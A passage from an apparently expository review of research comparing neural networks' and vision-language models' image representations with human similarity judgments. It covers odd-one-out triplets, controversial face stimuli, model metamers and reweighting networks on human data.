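After the linear fit, all the image–text and JFT-3B networks scored between 60% and 61.5%, about 90% of the 67.2% ceiling, or roughly 80% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. The image–text networks scored about the same despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that larger image collections alone will close the gap. The fitting method also matters. Avitan and Golan used more human choices and a different way of limiting the fit, which brought several networks close to the ceiling, but none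 was significantly better than all the others.

A network's accuracy also varies widely between kinds of object. To measure this, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a model with 45 dimensions that they had fitted to the human choices. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raises the best possible score to 100%, and sorted them by the dimension that the two most similar objects shared most strongly. Networks did well on food and animals, and poorly on objects related to sport or royalty.

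ImageNet networks made many errors even on triplets where VICE predicted that people would be very consistent. Noise can't explain much of this mismatch. The image–text networks and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors on these triplets, so most of their remaining errors must be on triplets where people's preferences are less clear.

### Newer networks and vision-language models

Later work mostly supports the finding that better or larger networks don't automatically match human choices more closely. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 500 THINGS triplets. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn each image into a vector. The researchers scored these with the cosine rule and no fitting. The other 30 were vision-language models, which received all three photographs side by side, numbered 1 to 3, and answered in text.

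| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | encoder, trained on labels | 0.296 |
| ResNet-50 | encoder, trained on labels | 0.426 |
| DINOv2 | encoder, self-supervised | 0.432 |
| SigLIP2 | encoder, image–text | 0.434 |
| CLIP-B/32 | encoder, image–text | 0.498 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | open vision-language model | 0.386 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed vision-language model | 0.488 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed vision-language model | 0.524 |
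| GPT-5.5 | closed vision-language model | 0.562 |

The best encoder was CLIP-B/32, a 2021 model that beat newer networks such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Most of the encoders were of similar, moderate size, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of scale. With 500 triplets, the margin of error on each score is up to 0.044, so many of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance.

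None of the seven open vision-language models did better than a model that always answers "1", which would score 0.39 on these triplets. Some of them gave nearly the same answer every time. The closed models did much better as a group, and 10 of the 23 scored higher than CLIP-B/32. Newer and larger versions were not reliably better. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest in its family, scored 0.546, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 0.392.

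As with ratings, a good score here doesn't show that any of a model's layers arranges images as people do.

Athreya and Malladi compare these scores with a ceiling of 0.863, which they describe as the consistency of the human choices on retesting. In THINGS, this is the rate at which one person repeats their own answer, so it isn't the ceiling for a model that predicts other people's answers. If the target is a single person's answer, the ceiling is about 0.68. The paper describes the target as the most common answer among many people, and a perfect model could score close to 1 on that. GPT-5.5's score is 65% of 0.863, 83% of 0.68 and 56% of 1.

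The same study included 120 triplets of coloured squares, with human answers from an earlier experiment on perceived colour differences. DINOv2 was the best encoder on that test, at 0.700, while CLIP-B/32 scored 0.508. DINOv2 also beat CLIP in the arrangement study by Kurilenko and colleagues, where people were told to judge visual similarity. People judging THINGS triplets are free to use what they know about the objects, which may favour networks trained with text. A ranking of networks from one kind of similarity judgment therefore may not apply to another.

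### Dimensions that many networks share

Networks with very different designs may still share some structure, and this shared structure is closer to human judgments. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined 162 vision models, using 12 photographs of each THINGS object. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in the layer before the output and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on each dimension. A dimension's weights might be high for all animals, or for all images with a certain texture.

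To measure how "universal" a dimension is, the researchers matched it with the most similar available dimension in each of the other models and averaged the agreement after correcting for chance. Online workers who looked at each dimension's highest-weighted images found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. In most of the highly universal dimensions, the images shared an object or a concept, and sometimes they also looked similar.

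Models whose dimensions were more universal on average also predicted odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). To test the dimensions more directly, the researchers split each model's 50 dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half, and predicted the choices from each half separately. The universal halves scored 42% on average and the model-specific halves 37%.

The comparison of halves within each model is better evidence than the correlation across models, which depends partly on which models were in the set. Twenty-five of the models were ResNet-50 networks trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise from photographs, and their universality was far below the median. Such networks would probably score low on both measures for many reasons.

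Universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy or the number of parameters, as was triplet accuracy in the earlier study. Mahner and colleagues also found no reliable effect of training data on universality in their main comparisons, but training data did seem to matter for predicting human choices, so universality can't fully explain a network's match with people.

Unfitted scores may be low partly because of model-specific dimensions. These contributed about as much to a network's similarities as universal dimensions did, even though they predicted human choices less well. The cosine rule cannot correct for this. A fitted evaluation can give the model-specific dimensions less weight, which would raise the network's score without adding anything new to its representation.

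### When another image sets the context

All of these scores are based on the assumption that the similarity of two images does not depend on what else is on the screen. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used ImageNet-HSJ, an existing dataset of trials in which people saw one central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They made six triplets from each trial by combining the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones. They treated the rejected photograph as the odd one out and the central photograph as the context.

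One triplet consists of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, a model groups the canoe and the cart as vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. If the central photograph shows a deer, people pick the canoe, because the dog and the cart's horse are both animals.

To capture this, the researchers trained a small network that takes the vector of the context image c and produces a matrix A_c. The similarity of images i and j in that context is

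s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' vectors after a fitted transformation that is the same in every context. The matrix strengthens some directions of the representation and weakens others, so a deer can make "animal" count for more than "vehicle". For comparison, the researchers also fitted a version without the context matrix.

| Network | Unfitted | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
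|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
| SigLIP | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |

The "human-aligned" networks are versions that other researchers had already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. For the human-aligned DINOv2, fitting without context added only 0.021, and including context added another 0.089. Across all six networks tested, context added between 0.067 and 0.100.

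There is little reason to expect the same gain on THINGS triplets. In ImageNet-HSJ, people chose the images most similar to a central photograph, so a model that ignores this photograph lacks information it needs to predict their choices. A THINGS triplet has no central image, so any effect of context has to come from the three images themselves. A simple control for ImageNet-HSJ would be to compare each of the three photographs with the central one and call the least similar one the odd one out. This would show how much of the gain requires a representation that changes with context.

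The triplets are also indirect, since nobody was asked which of the three photographs was the odd one out. Born and colleagues acknowledge that two photographs can resemble the central one in different ways without resembling each other. Born and colleagues also split the data by trial, so a photograph in the test trials could have appeared in training too. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a harder test, evaluating their fitted networks on new objects.

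The upper bound in this study is less certain than the one for THINGS because only one participant answered each trial. Without repeated answers to compare, Born and colleagues grouped trials whose photographs came from the same ImageNet categories, took the share of the most common answer in each group, and averaged these shares.

This estimate can be too high or too low. If a group contains only a few answers, the share of the most common one tends to be too high. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the correct ceiling is 0.60, and a group has two answers. They match 46% of the time, which gives a share of 1, and differ 54% of the time, which gives a share of 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.73. The estimate can be too low because two photographs of the same category can differ in ways that change people's answers, and pooling them makes people look less consistent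 than they are. A score of 0.687 is a clear improvement on 0.598, but its distance from the true ceiling is hard to judge.

### Choosing between two versions of an image

THINGS triplets mostly contain objects from very different categories, so they are of little use for studying finer visual differences. To study these, researchers often use a two-choice task, in which people see a reference image and two others, and pick which of the two looks more like the reference.

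With two alternatives, chance is 50%. If a share p of people choose one alternative, the best predictor is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.8, the ceiling is 80% and agreement between two people is 68%. A network that scores 65% on such images is halfway from chance to the ceiling, while the same score on THINGS triplets would be over 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling for that task.

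*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early example, and it introduced LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity"). People chose which of two distorted versions of a small image patch, for instance one blurred and one noisy, looked more like the original. Distances between network activations predicted these choices better than older formulas based on pixels and local image statistics. Researchers still widely use LPIPS to check how closely a compressed or reconstructed image resembles the original.

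This task depends on different information than object triplets do. Muttenthaler and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the middle layers of small networks best match judgments of distorted images. For their own triplets, the last layers were best and architecture hardly mattered. Blurring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the type of object it shows, so it may barely affect a layer that mainly represents object type.

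*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) covers differences between these two extremes. An image generator produced the alternatives, which usually showed the same kind of subject as the reference but differed in features such as pose, layout or colour. The researchers kept only the triplets on which all the participants agreed, and fine-tuned existing networks to predict the choices. This filtering puts the noise ceiling close to 100%, but it also removes the triplets on which people disagree, so a high score doesn't show that a network can predict choices in those cases.

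DreamSim was still a strong predictor in 2026, when it did better than brain-encoding models in the study by Chong and colleagues.

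## Experiments with images chosen to make models disagree

Researchers can tell similar models apart by deliberately choosing images for which the models predict different judgments. They call such images controversial stimuli.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why random images often fail to distinguish between networks. Networks are flexible learners, so different ones can make similar predictions for images like those they were trained on. Different kinds of dissimilarity also tend to be correlated. Two faces with different bone structure usually also differ in skin colour and in their pixels, so a network that responds to shape and one that responds to pixels will rank pairs of faces in a similar order.

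Models can't all predict human judgments well on controversial images. If two models' predictions correlate at r, the average of their correlations with a person's judgments can't exceed √((1 + r)/2). For r = 0.81, the average among the face models that Jozwik and colleagues tested, this limit is 0.95, so both models could be nearly perfect. For images on which r is 0, the limit drops to 0.71. If one model's correlation with the person's judgments is then 0.90, the other's can be at most 0.44.

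### From digits to faces

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method with networks that recognise handwritten digits. To set network A against network B, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise a score such as

min{ P_A(7), P_B(3) }

where P_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image being a 7. The score is high only if A is confident of a 7 and B is confident of a 3. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever people see in the image. An older method, maximum differentiation competition, changes an image so that one model's response rises or falls while the other's stays fixed.

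Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary images of digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. A generative network predicted the ratings best. It recognises a digit by how well its model of that digit could have produced the image. People often saw nothing recognisable in images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, which is evidence against both classifiers. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small images of objects, a hybrid of a generative network and an ordinary classifier predicted the ratings best.

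No network reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling in either experiment. On the ordinary digits, the ordinary classifiers predicted people's answers better than the generative network did. The true model should predict them best on both kinds of image. In a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that such experiments usually show that all current models are wrong, though some less so than others.

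Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, adapted the method to similarity judgments. They compared six networks on three sets of computer-generated faces, with 30 people judging each set. One set was random, one had pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different (the systematic set), and one was chosen to make the networks disagree (the controversial set). No network significantly beat all the others on the random or systematic set. People judged the systematic pairs very consistently, so the noise ceiling was high, and every network came close to it. On the controversial set, a network trained to recover the settings of the graphics program that had drawn each face beat the other five, and it did so again on a second controversial set.

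### Six networks, three kinds of face

The 2026 study by Guo and colleagues is a much larger version of this experiment. All six networks use the VGG-16 architecture but differ in training task and training images.

| Name used here | Training task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | name the object | ImageNet photographs |
| Photo identifier | name the person | face photographs |
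| Synthetic identifier | name the person | faces from the Basel face model (BFM) |
| Photo autoencoder | compress and rebuild the image | face photographs |
| Synthetic autoencoder | compress and rebuild the image | BFM faces |
| Inverse renderer | recover the settings that produced the image | BFM faces |

The inverse renderer estimates 508 numbers for each image, which describe the face's shape, texture and expression, the direction of the head, and the direction and strength of the light. The two identifiers learn to ignore pose and lighting because these vary between images of the same person, but an autoencoder has to keep this information to rebuild the image.

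The test faces came from three families:

- *Frontal faces*, generated with the BFM and all seen from straight ahead.
- *Pose-varied faces*, also from the BFM, in which the heads in a pair were turned 45 degrees apart. All six pairs in a trial shared the same two viewing angles, so pose couldn't make one pair look more different than another.
- *Photorealistic faces* from StyleGAN3, an image generator. These also vary in lighting, hair and background.

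For each family, the researchers made 12 random sets and 12 controversial sets of 72 face pairs, and 12 people judged each set, for a total of 72 sets and 864 people. Each person ordered six pairs per trial and saw each of the 12 trials twice. The researchers averaged the two placements of each pair.

They also excluded 253 people who failed checks on practice answers, speed or consistency between the two repetitions. The ceiling is therefore based on fairly careful observers, and would probably have been lower if they had included everyone.

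### How the controversial faces were made

A researcher can't know in advance which network people resemble, so the method treats each network in turn as the source of people's judgments and estimates how easily an experiment with the current faces would identify that network. It then changes the faces to make this easier.

The calculation uses the extra copies of each network that Guo and colleagues had trained from different starting weights. Let ψ(a, b) be the correlation between the dissimilarities predicted by a and b, calculated within each trial and averaged over trials. For network m, the advantage of the right answer is

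advantage(m) = ψ(m, second copy of m) − highest ψ(m, any other network)

The quantity to maximise is the average, over all six networks, of

−e^(−10 × advantage)

Suppose a network's second copy predicts its dissimilarities at 0.9 and the best rival does so at 0.8. The copy's advantage is 0.1, and the formula gives −0.37. Increasing the advantage to 0.2 improves the value to −0.14. If the rival instead does better than the copy by 0.1, the value is −2.72. The search therefore gains most by separating networks that would be confused with another in the experiment, and gains little by separating networks that are already far apart.

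The second copy prevents the search from exploiting chance effects of a single training run. If two networks disagreed about a pair of faces only because of their starting weights, two copies of the same network would disagree about it too, and the advantage would not grow.

In the full version, each of a network's 16 layers is used in turn to generate the judgments, and every network is represented by the layer that best matches them. This resembles the later analysis, in which Guo and colleagues chose each network's layer by leave-one-participant-out cross-validation. It also avoids wasting effort on separating neighbouring layers of the same network.

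The search changes the parameters of the face generator instead of the pixels, so the results still look like faces. For BFM faces, the researchers kept every shape and texture parameter within two standard deviations of the average face. For photorealistic faces, they added a penalty for images that a face detector didn't recognise as faces. They generated 36 controversial sets per family, discarded those with visible flaws, and kept the 12 from which they could best identify the source of simulated judgments.

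The formula doesn't include real human judgments. The search looks for faces on which the networks disagree, and these may not be the faces they get most wrong.

### A unit for the gap to the ceiling

Guo and colleagues report differences between scores on the Fisher-transformed scale, which converts a correlation ρ to

z = ½ ln( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

Near zero, z and ρ are almost the same, so a rise in ρ from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.10 to z. Closer to 1 the scale stretches, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.37. The correlations are transformed because the regression that compares the networks assumes the same chance variation at every level. This is roughly true of z, but correlations near 1 have little room to vary.

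The gap, Δz, is the noise ceiling's average z minus the network's. These comparisons use the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so the real gap may be somewhat larger.

A gap in average z can't be converted back into a difference in ρ here, because the researchers transformed the correlation from each trial before averaging. With only six pairs in a trial, a prediction sometimes matches a person's order exactly. A correlation of 1 would have an infinite z, so they capped correlations just below 1, giving these trials a z of 7.25. If two neighbouring pairs are swapped, ρ drops only to 0.943, but z drops to 1.76.

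The gaps therefore depend heavily on how often a prediction is exactly right. In an extreme case, a gap of 0.44 could arise if the ceiling's prediction were exactly right on 8% of trials, the network's prediction had one such swap on each of those trials, and the two tied on all the others. The average ρ would then differ by only about 0.005. The real gaps don't come from perfect trials alone, since the networks are also below the ceiling in the plots of ordinary correlations. But Δz is more useful for comparing networks with each other than for judging how far a network falls below the ceiling.

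### How far the networks fell short

The table shows each network's gap to the ceiling. Smaller numbers are better, and the smallest in each column is in bold.

| Network | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Pose-varied, random | Pose-varied, controversial | Photorealistic, random | Photorealistic, controversial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 0.534 | **0.523** | **0.443** |
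| Photo identifier | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.601 | 0.723 | **0.420** | 0.572 | 0.456 |
| Inverse renderer | 0.158 | **0.246** | **0.501** | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.813 | 0.462 |
| Photo autoencoder | **0.140** | 0.277 | 0.507 | **0.471** | 0.707 | 0.837 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic identifier | 0.185 | 0.377 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.501 |
| Synthetic autoencoder | 0.189 | 0.501 | 0.568 | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.800 | 0.591 |

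Every network was significantly below the ceiling in every condition. The smallest gap, 0.140 on random frontal faces, has a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.211.

Controversial faces widened the best network's gap from 0.140 to 0.246 in the frontal family, and from 0.420 to 0.523 in the photorealistic family. Each increase is about twice its standard error, so neither is estimated very precisely. On pose-varied faces the gap narrowed from 0.501 to 0.471, a change well within chance. Controversial images therefore don't always make the best network look worse.

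The selected pairs increased the distance between the best and worst networks in every family, as the search was designed to do. It grew from 0.06 for random pairs to 0.26 on frontal faces, and from 0.10 to 0.32 on pose-varied faces. On photorealistic faces it was already 0.30 for random pairs and rose only to 0.31.

Turning the heads widened the gap much more than optimising the faces did. On random pairs, the best network's gap was 0.140 when the faces were frontal and 0.501 when the heads were turned. All six networks looked good on random frontal faces because those faces didn't vary in head angle, which people handle easily but the networks don't.

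Gaps from different families are not strictly comparable, however, because noise shrinks the gap for any family that people agree less about.

A typical network's score on controversial images is also low partly because of how the images are chosen. If six networks' predictions were uncorrelated with one another, their average correlation with any person's judgments could not exceed √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, even if that person's judgments contained no noise. This limit applies only to the average, so one network could still reach the noise ceiling, which is a good reason to focus on the gap between the best network and the ceiling. In the 2022 paper, Golan and colleagues compare controversial stimuli to a magnifying glass for the differences between models, and advise using the scores to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

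### Which networks won

On random frontal faces, no network was significantly better than any other. On controversial frontal faces, the synthetic identifier and synthetic autoencoder did significantly worse than the other four, which were indistinguishable from one another.

This result is weaker for the inverse renderer than its 2022 result, when it beat all five rivals on the same kind of face. It again had the smallest gap, but its lead over the object classifier was only 0.029, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.079. The 2022 analysis tested differences only across participants, who had all judged one set of faces. The new study is better evidence because it used 12 sets. Other changes between the studies may also have contributed to the weaker result.

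The inverse renderer and the photo autoencoder beat the other four networks on controversial pose-varied faces. The photo identifier beat all five others on random photorealistic faces, but tied for first with the object classifier on controversial ones, where the inverse renderer was among the worst.

When Guo and colleagues pooled all six conditions, the object classifier (0.443), the photo identifier (0.456) and the inverse renderer (0.462) tied for first place. Each did significantly better than the other three networks. The researchers suggest that human face perception may be optimised both to infer the causes of an image, such as the shape of a head, and to pick out features that distinguish people or things under natural variation.

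The tie depends on the mix of faces. The pooled analysis gives all six conditions the same weight, and four of them used BFM faces, the kind the inverse renderer was trained on. If BFM and photorealistic faces counted equally, the averages from the table would be 0.47 for both the object classifier and the photo identifier, and 0.52 for the inverse renderer. The tie would then probably be between two networks instead of three.

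The differences between networks are also small compared with how far they all fall short of the noise ceiling. In the pooled analysis, the best network scores 0.148 above the worst and 0.443 below the ceiling.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that training on photographs usually leads to more humanlike representations than training on synthetic faces. Their design allows 12 direct comparisons between photo-trained and synthetic-trained networks, one for each of two tasks (identification and autoencoding) in each of six conditions. The photo-trained network was significantly better in six comparisons, and four showed no clear difference. The synthetic-trained network was significantly better in the other two, both of which involved identifying people across poses. On photorealistic faces, where training on photographs should help most, the photo-trained autoencoder did no better than the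 synthetic-trained one.

### Does the moving layer rule out a single human space?

Middle layers matched human judgments best for frontal faces, but late layers did for photorealistic faces, at least in the two most successful networks. The middle layers did worse on pose-varied faces, especially in the controversial sets, where some networks matched people best with early layers and others with late ones.

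Guo and colleagues infer that no single layer of these networks corresponds to the space people use to judge similarity. They add that people may draw on both lower and higher levels of visual processing.

The evidence for the first claim is strong, mainly because even the layer chosen to fit the other participants fell significantly short of the ceiling in every condition. A layer that matched the human space would reach the ceiling, apart from chance variation, on every kind of face. The best-fitting layer also changed between families, so no layer is reliably the best approximation.

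The suggestion that people combine several levels is much less certain, because the best-matching layer would also change between sets of faces if people always used one fixed space that resembled none of the layers. Each layer would then approximate that space imperfectly, with errors that matter more for some faces than for others. For example, a middle layer could match human judgments well when all heads face forwards and fail when they turn, even if people judged both sets in the same way.

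People may also have judged the image families differently. Different participants saw each family, and participants who saw photorealistic faces were also told to ignore the background. Each trial's scale ran up to the most dissimilar pair in that trial, so every judgment was made relative to the other pairs on the screen.

The distance measure is another possible cause. Squared Euclidean distance gives every unit in a layer the same weight. If turning a head strongly activates many units that are irrelevant to people's judgments, a layer could contain the right information and still rank the pairs badly. A stronger test would fit one weighting of one or more layers to judgments of some kinds of face, then use it unchanged to predict judgments of another kind. If a combination of early and late layers succeeded where each layer alone failed, this would support the idea that people draw on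 several levels.

### What limits the face study

All six networks share one architecture, so the ranking might change with another. Guo and colleagues mention recurrent networks, in which later processing can feed back into earlier processing, as an important next test.

The study used only one network for each combination of task and training images, so each score also reflects details of how the researchers trained that network. Inverse rendering was paired only with synthetic faces and object classification only with photographs, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the images. The inverse renderer did best on faces from the generator it had learned to invert, and the photo identifier did best on faces that look like photographs. Similarity between training and test images could explain part of both results.

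The researchers also did not fit the models' representations to the human judgments, because they wanted to find out whether a training task alone leads to humanlike representations. The gap was therefore measured on unadjusted representations, and reweighting each layer's features might reduce it.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

A similar experiment with categories shows more clearly how results depend on which networks the images target. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that resist adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Training on such images makes a network more robust, and earlier studies had found that it also makes networks more humanlike in some ways.

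The researchers paired each of four robust ImageNet classifiers with every other. For each pair, they used an image generator to create pictures that the two networks confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

On images designed to make one network disagree with another, the four networks agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority choice of nine participants matched the tenth's 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten participants agreed, so human inconsistency doesn't explain their poor results.

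The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and a person's choice could match only one of them. But the four networks' individual scores could have differed. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgments than the others, but not how far they all are from those judgments, because four equally good networks would also score about 50% on images selected for their disagreements.

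Networks that had no part in creating an image provide better evidence on that question. When the four networks judged images designed for the other three, they agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 17 networks' average was about halfway between chance and the lower bound of the ceiling, 85.9%. They would probably do better on ordinary photographs, since two robust classifiers had disagreed about every image in the test.

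Among these 17 networks, the more robust ones didn't agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to its training images. It doesn't determine where the boundary between two categories should lie for images further away, which people still classify consistently.

For the face study, this means the controversial sets allow a fair comparison only among the six networks used to make them. A seventh network tested on the same faces might score higher simply because nobody had searched for its weaknesses.

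### Images that a network can't tell apart

Researchers can also test a single network by looking for images that it treats as the same but people see as different. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls these images model metamers, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that look the same colour to people.

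To make a metamer of a photograph, researchers record the activations that the photograph produces in a chosen layer. They then start from random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations. In a network that processes an image strictly layer by layer, all later layers also match, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. This is an extreme case for a similarity comparison. The layer's distance between the two images is close to zero, so it predicts that they should look almost identical.

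Feather and colleagues gave people the easier task of assigning each metamer to one of 16 categories. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. For ten standard image classifiers, recognition fell towards chance for metamers made from late layers, and many of those metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels. This matters for studies of similarity because late layers often match people's judgments of sampled photographs best. A layer can rank the similarity of ordinary photographs much as people do and still produce the same response to a picture of a dog and a patch of noise.

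Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). Similarly, robustness didn't predict agreement with people in the later study of categories.

Most metamers from the late layers of a standard network were also unrecognisable to other networks. Across networks and layers, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can measure a person's brain precisely enough to create the corresponding images.

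Metamers can show that a layer discards information that people use, and at which stage the network loses it, but not that the layer is a good model of perception. A network that copied its input would pass the test perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. Yet the distances between its representations would be differences between pixels, which poorly predict what people find similar.

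## Fitting and training networks on human judgments

Guo and colleagues measured the gaps in their face study with an unfitted evaluation, which uses a layer's distances as they are. A network can do badly on such a test even if it contains the information needed to predict the judgments. For example, thousands of its units might respond to texture and only a few to whether something is alive. In a fitted evaluation, researchers first adjust the representation to match human data. The meaning of the improved score depends on how much they allowed the representation to change.

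### From rescaled distances to retrained networks

The mildest adjustment is a monotonic transform, which stretches or compresses the distances without changing their order. It leaves rank correlations unchanged but can affect Pearson's correlation and the predicted probabilities of forced choices, which depend on the size of the distances.

A stronger adjustment gives each feature its own weight. The squared distance between images x and y becomes

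Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²

where wₖ is the weight of unit k. Suppose a layer has two units, one for animals and one for green backgrounds. A lizard on a leaf produces the activations (1, 3), a plant (0, 3) and a dog on a carpet (1, 0). The lizard's squared distance is 1 from the plant and 9 from the dog. With weights of 10 for the animal unit and 0.5 for the background unit, these distances become 10 and 4.5, so the lizard is now closer to the dog.

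This doesn't work if each unit mixes the two properties. Suppose the first unit instead gives the sum of the two numbers and the second gives the animal number minus the background number. The lizard is then at (4, −2), the plant at (3, −3) and the dog at (1, 1). For any positive weights, the lizard's squared distance from the dog is nine times its squared distance from the plant.

A full linear transform can separate the properties again, because it builds new features from weighted sums of the old ones. It replaces each image's vector x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. If the dot product measures similarity, the similarity of images i and j becomes

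S′ᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ + b)ᵀ(Wxⱼ + b)

In the example, adding the two units recovers the animal feature, which W can then strengthen.

Unlike these adjustments, retraining changes the network's weights, so a layer can come to represent properties that no weighted sum of its old activations would capture.

More flexible adjustments can also fit more noise. A layer with 4,096 units needs 4,096 feature weights, or a matrix W with 16.8 million entries, while 120 images provide only 7,140 pairs. Researchers therefore use regularisation, which penalises large adjustments. For feature weights, a common method is ridge regression, which minimises

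Σ(sᵢⱼ − ŝᵢⱼ)² + λ·Σwₖ²

Here sᵢⱼ is the human similarity, ŝᵢⱼ is the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose the λ for which the fitted model best predicts held-out data.

Researchers also need to test the fit on new images. Leaving out only some pairs is not enough, because each image in a left-out pair also appears in up to 118 of the pairs used for fitting. The fit can then reflect that people find one particular photograph unusual, which doesn't help predict their judgments of other photographs.

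### Reweighting object classifiers

Peterson and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of reweighting, using their six sets of 120 images. They tested four object classifiers, a network trained without labels (BiGAN), and a combination of two older types of hand-designed image features. The main comparison used each classifier's last hidden layer. VGG predicted the human ratings best on every image set, and BiGAN did worse than the hand-designed features.

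They then learned one weight per feature with ridge regression. The table shows what share of the variance in the average human ratings VGG explained (R²). The fitting could use other pairs containing the same images for "new pairs", but not for "new images".

| Image set | Unfitted | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
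| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mixed objects | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On new pairs, reweighting raised the average from 0.37 to 0.68, close to the average reliability of 0.71. On new images, the average was only 0.49, so about three fifths of the improvement depended on testing with the same photographs used for fitting. The difference was clearest for furniture, which scored 0.67 on new pairs and 0.35 on new images.

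Two of the scores on new pairs exceed the reliability of the human judgments. If that reliability is an uncorrected correlation between two halves of the raters, applying the Spearman-Brown formula would raise it from 0.65 to 0.79 for furniture.

The researchers also drew maps and tree diagrams of the animal similarities. Human ratings produced clearly separate clusters and a sensible taxonomy, but the unfitted VGG representation produced neither. Reweighting restored almost all of this structure. On a second set of animal photographs, reweighting separated primates from four-legged animals and stopped small land animals from being grouped with marine ones. Jozwik and colleagues found signs of a similar weakness in their 2017 study of objects.

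The weights did not transfer from one kind of object to another. In all 30 combinations, a network reweighted on one image set and tested on another did worse than the best unfitted network. Weights learned from animals explained only 2% of the variance in human similarity judgments of furniture. Peterson and colleagues point out that each set covers a small part of the space of images, so it provides information about only some of the features.

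Fitting all six sets together doubled the variance explained, from 30% to 60%. The paper also reports scores of 0.53 to 0.63 for weights learned from five sets and tested on the sixth, but these are weak evidence that the weights generalise to new domains. The score for fruits (0.63) is higher than the score from fitting to fruits directly (0.53), and the scores are lowest for the sets that are normally easiest to predict. Both patterns would make sense if the scores came from the five sets used for fitting instead of the sixth.

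A second experiment tested whether reweighting also helps predict how easily people learn groups of new images. The researchers sorted 120 new images of each kind into two, three or four groups, based on either the unfitted or the reweighted similarities. 2,880 people then learned the groups by guessing and receiving feedback. Reweighting made the groups easier to learn when the similarities came from network features, but harder when they came from hand-designed features. This is good evidence that reweighting the network features captured something general about how people see these kinds of object.

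### Predicting human dimensions first

Researchers can also fit a network to the dimensions that underlie people's judgments instead of to the similarities themselves. Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, used 49 dimensions that other researchers had derived from 1.46 million THINGS choices. For each network, they used ridge regression to predict an image's value on each dimension, such as how animal-related it is. From these values, they calculated how likely people would be to keep two images together in an odd-one-out task, averaged over all possible third images.

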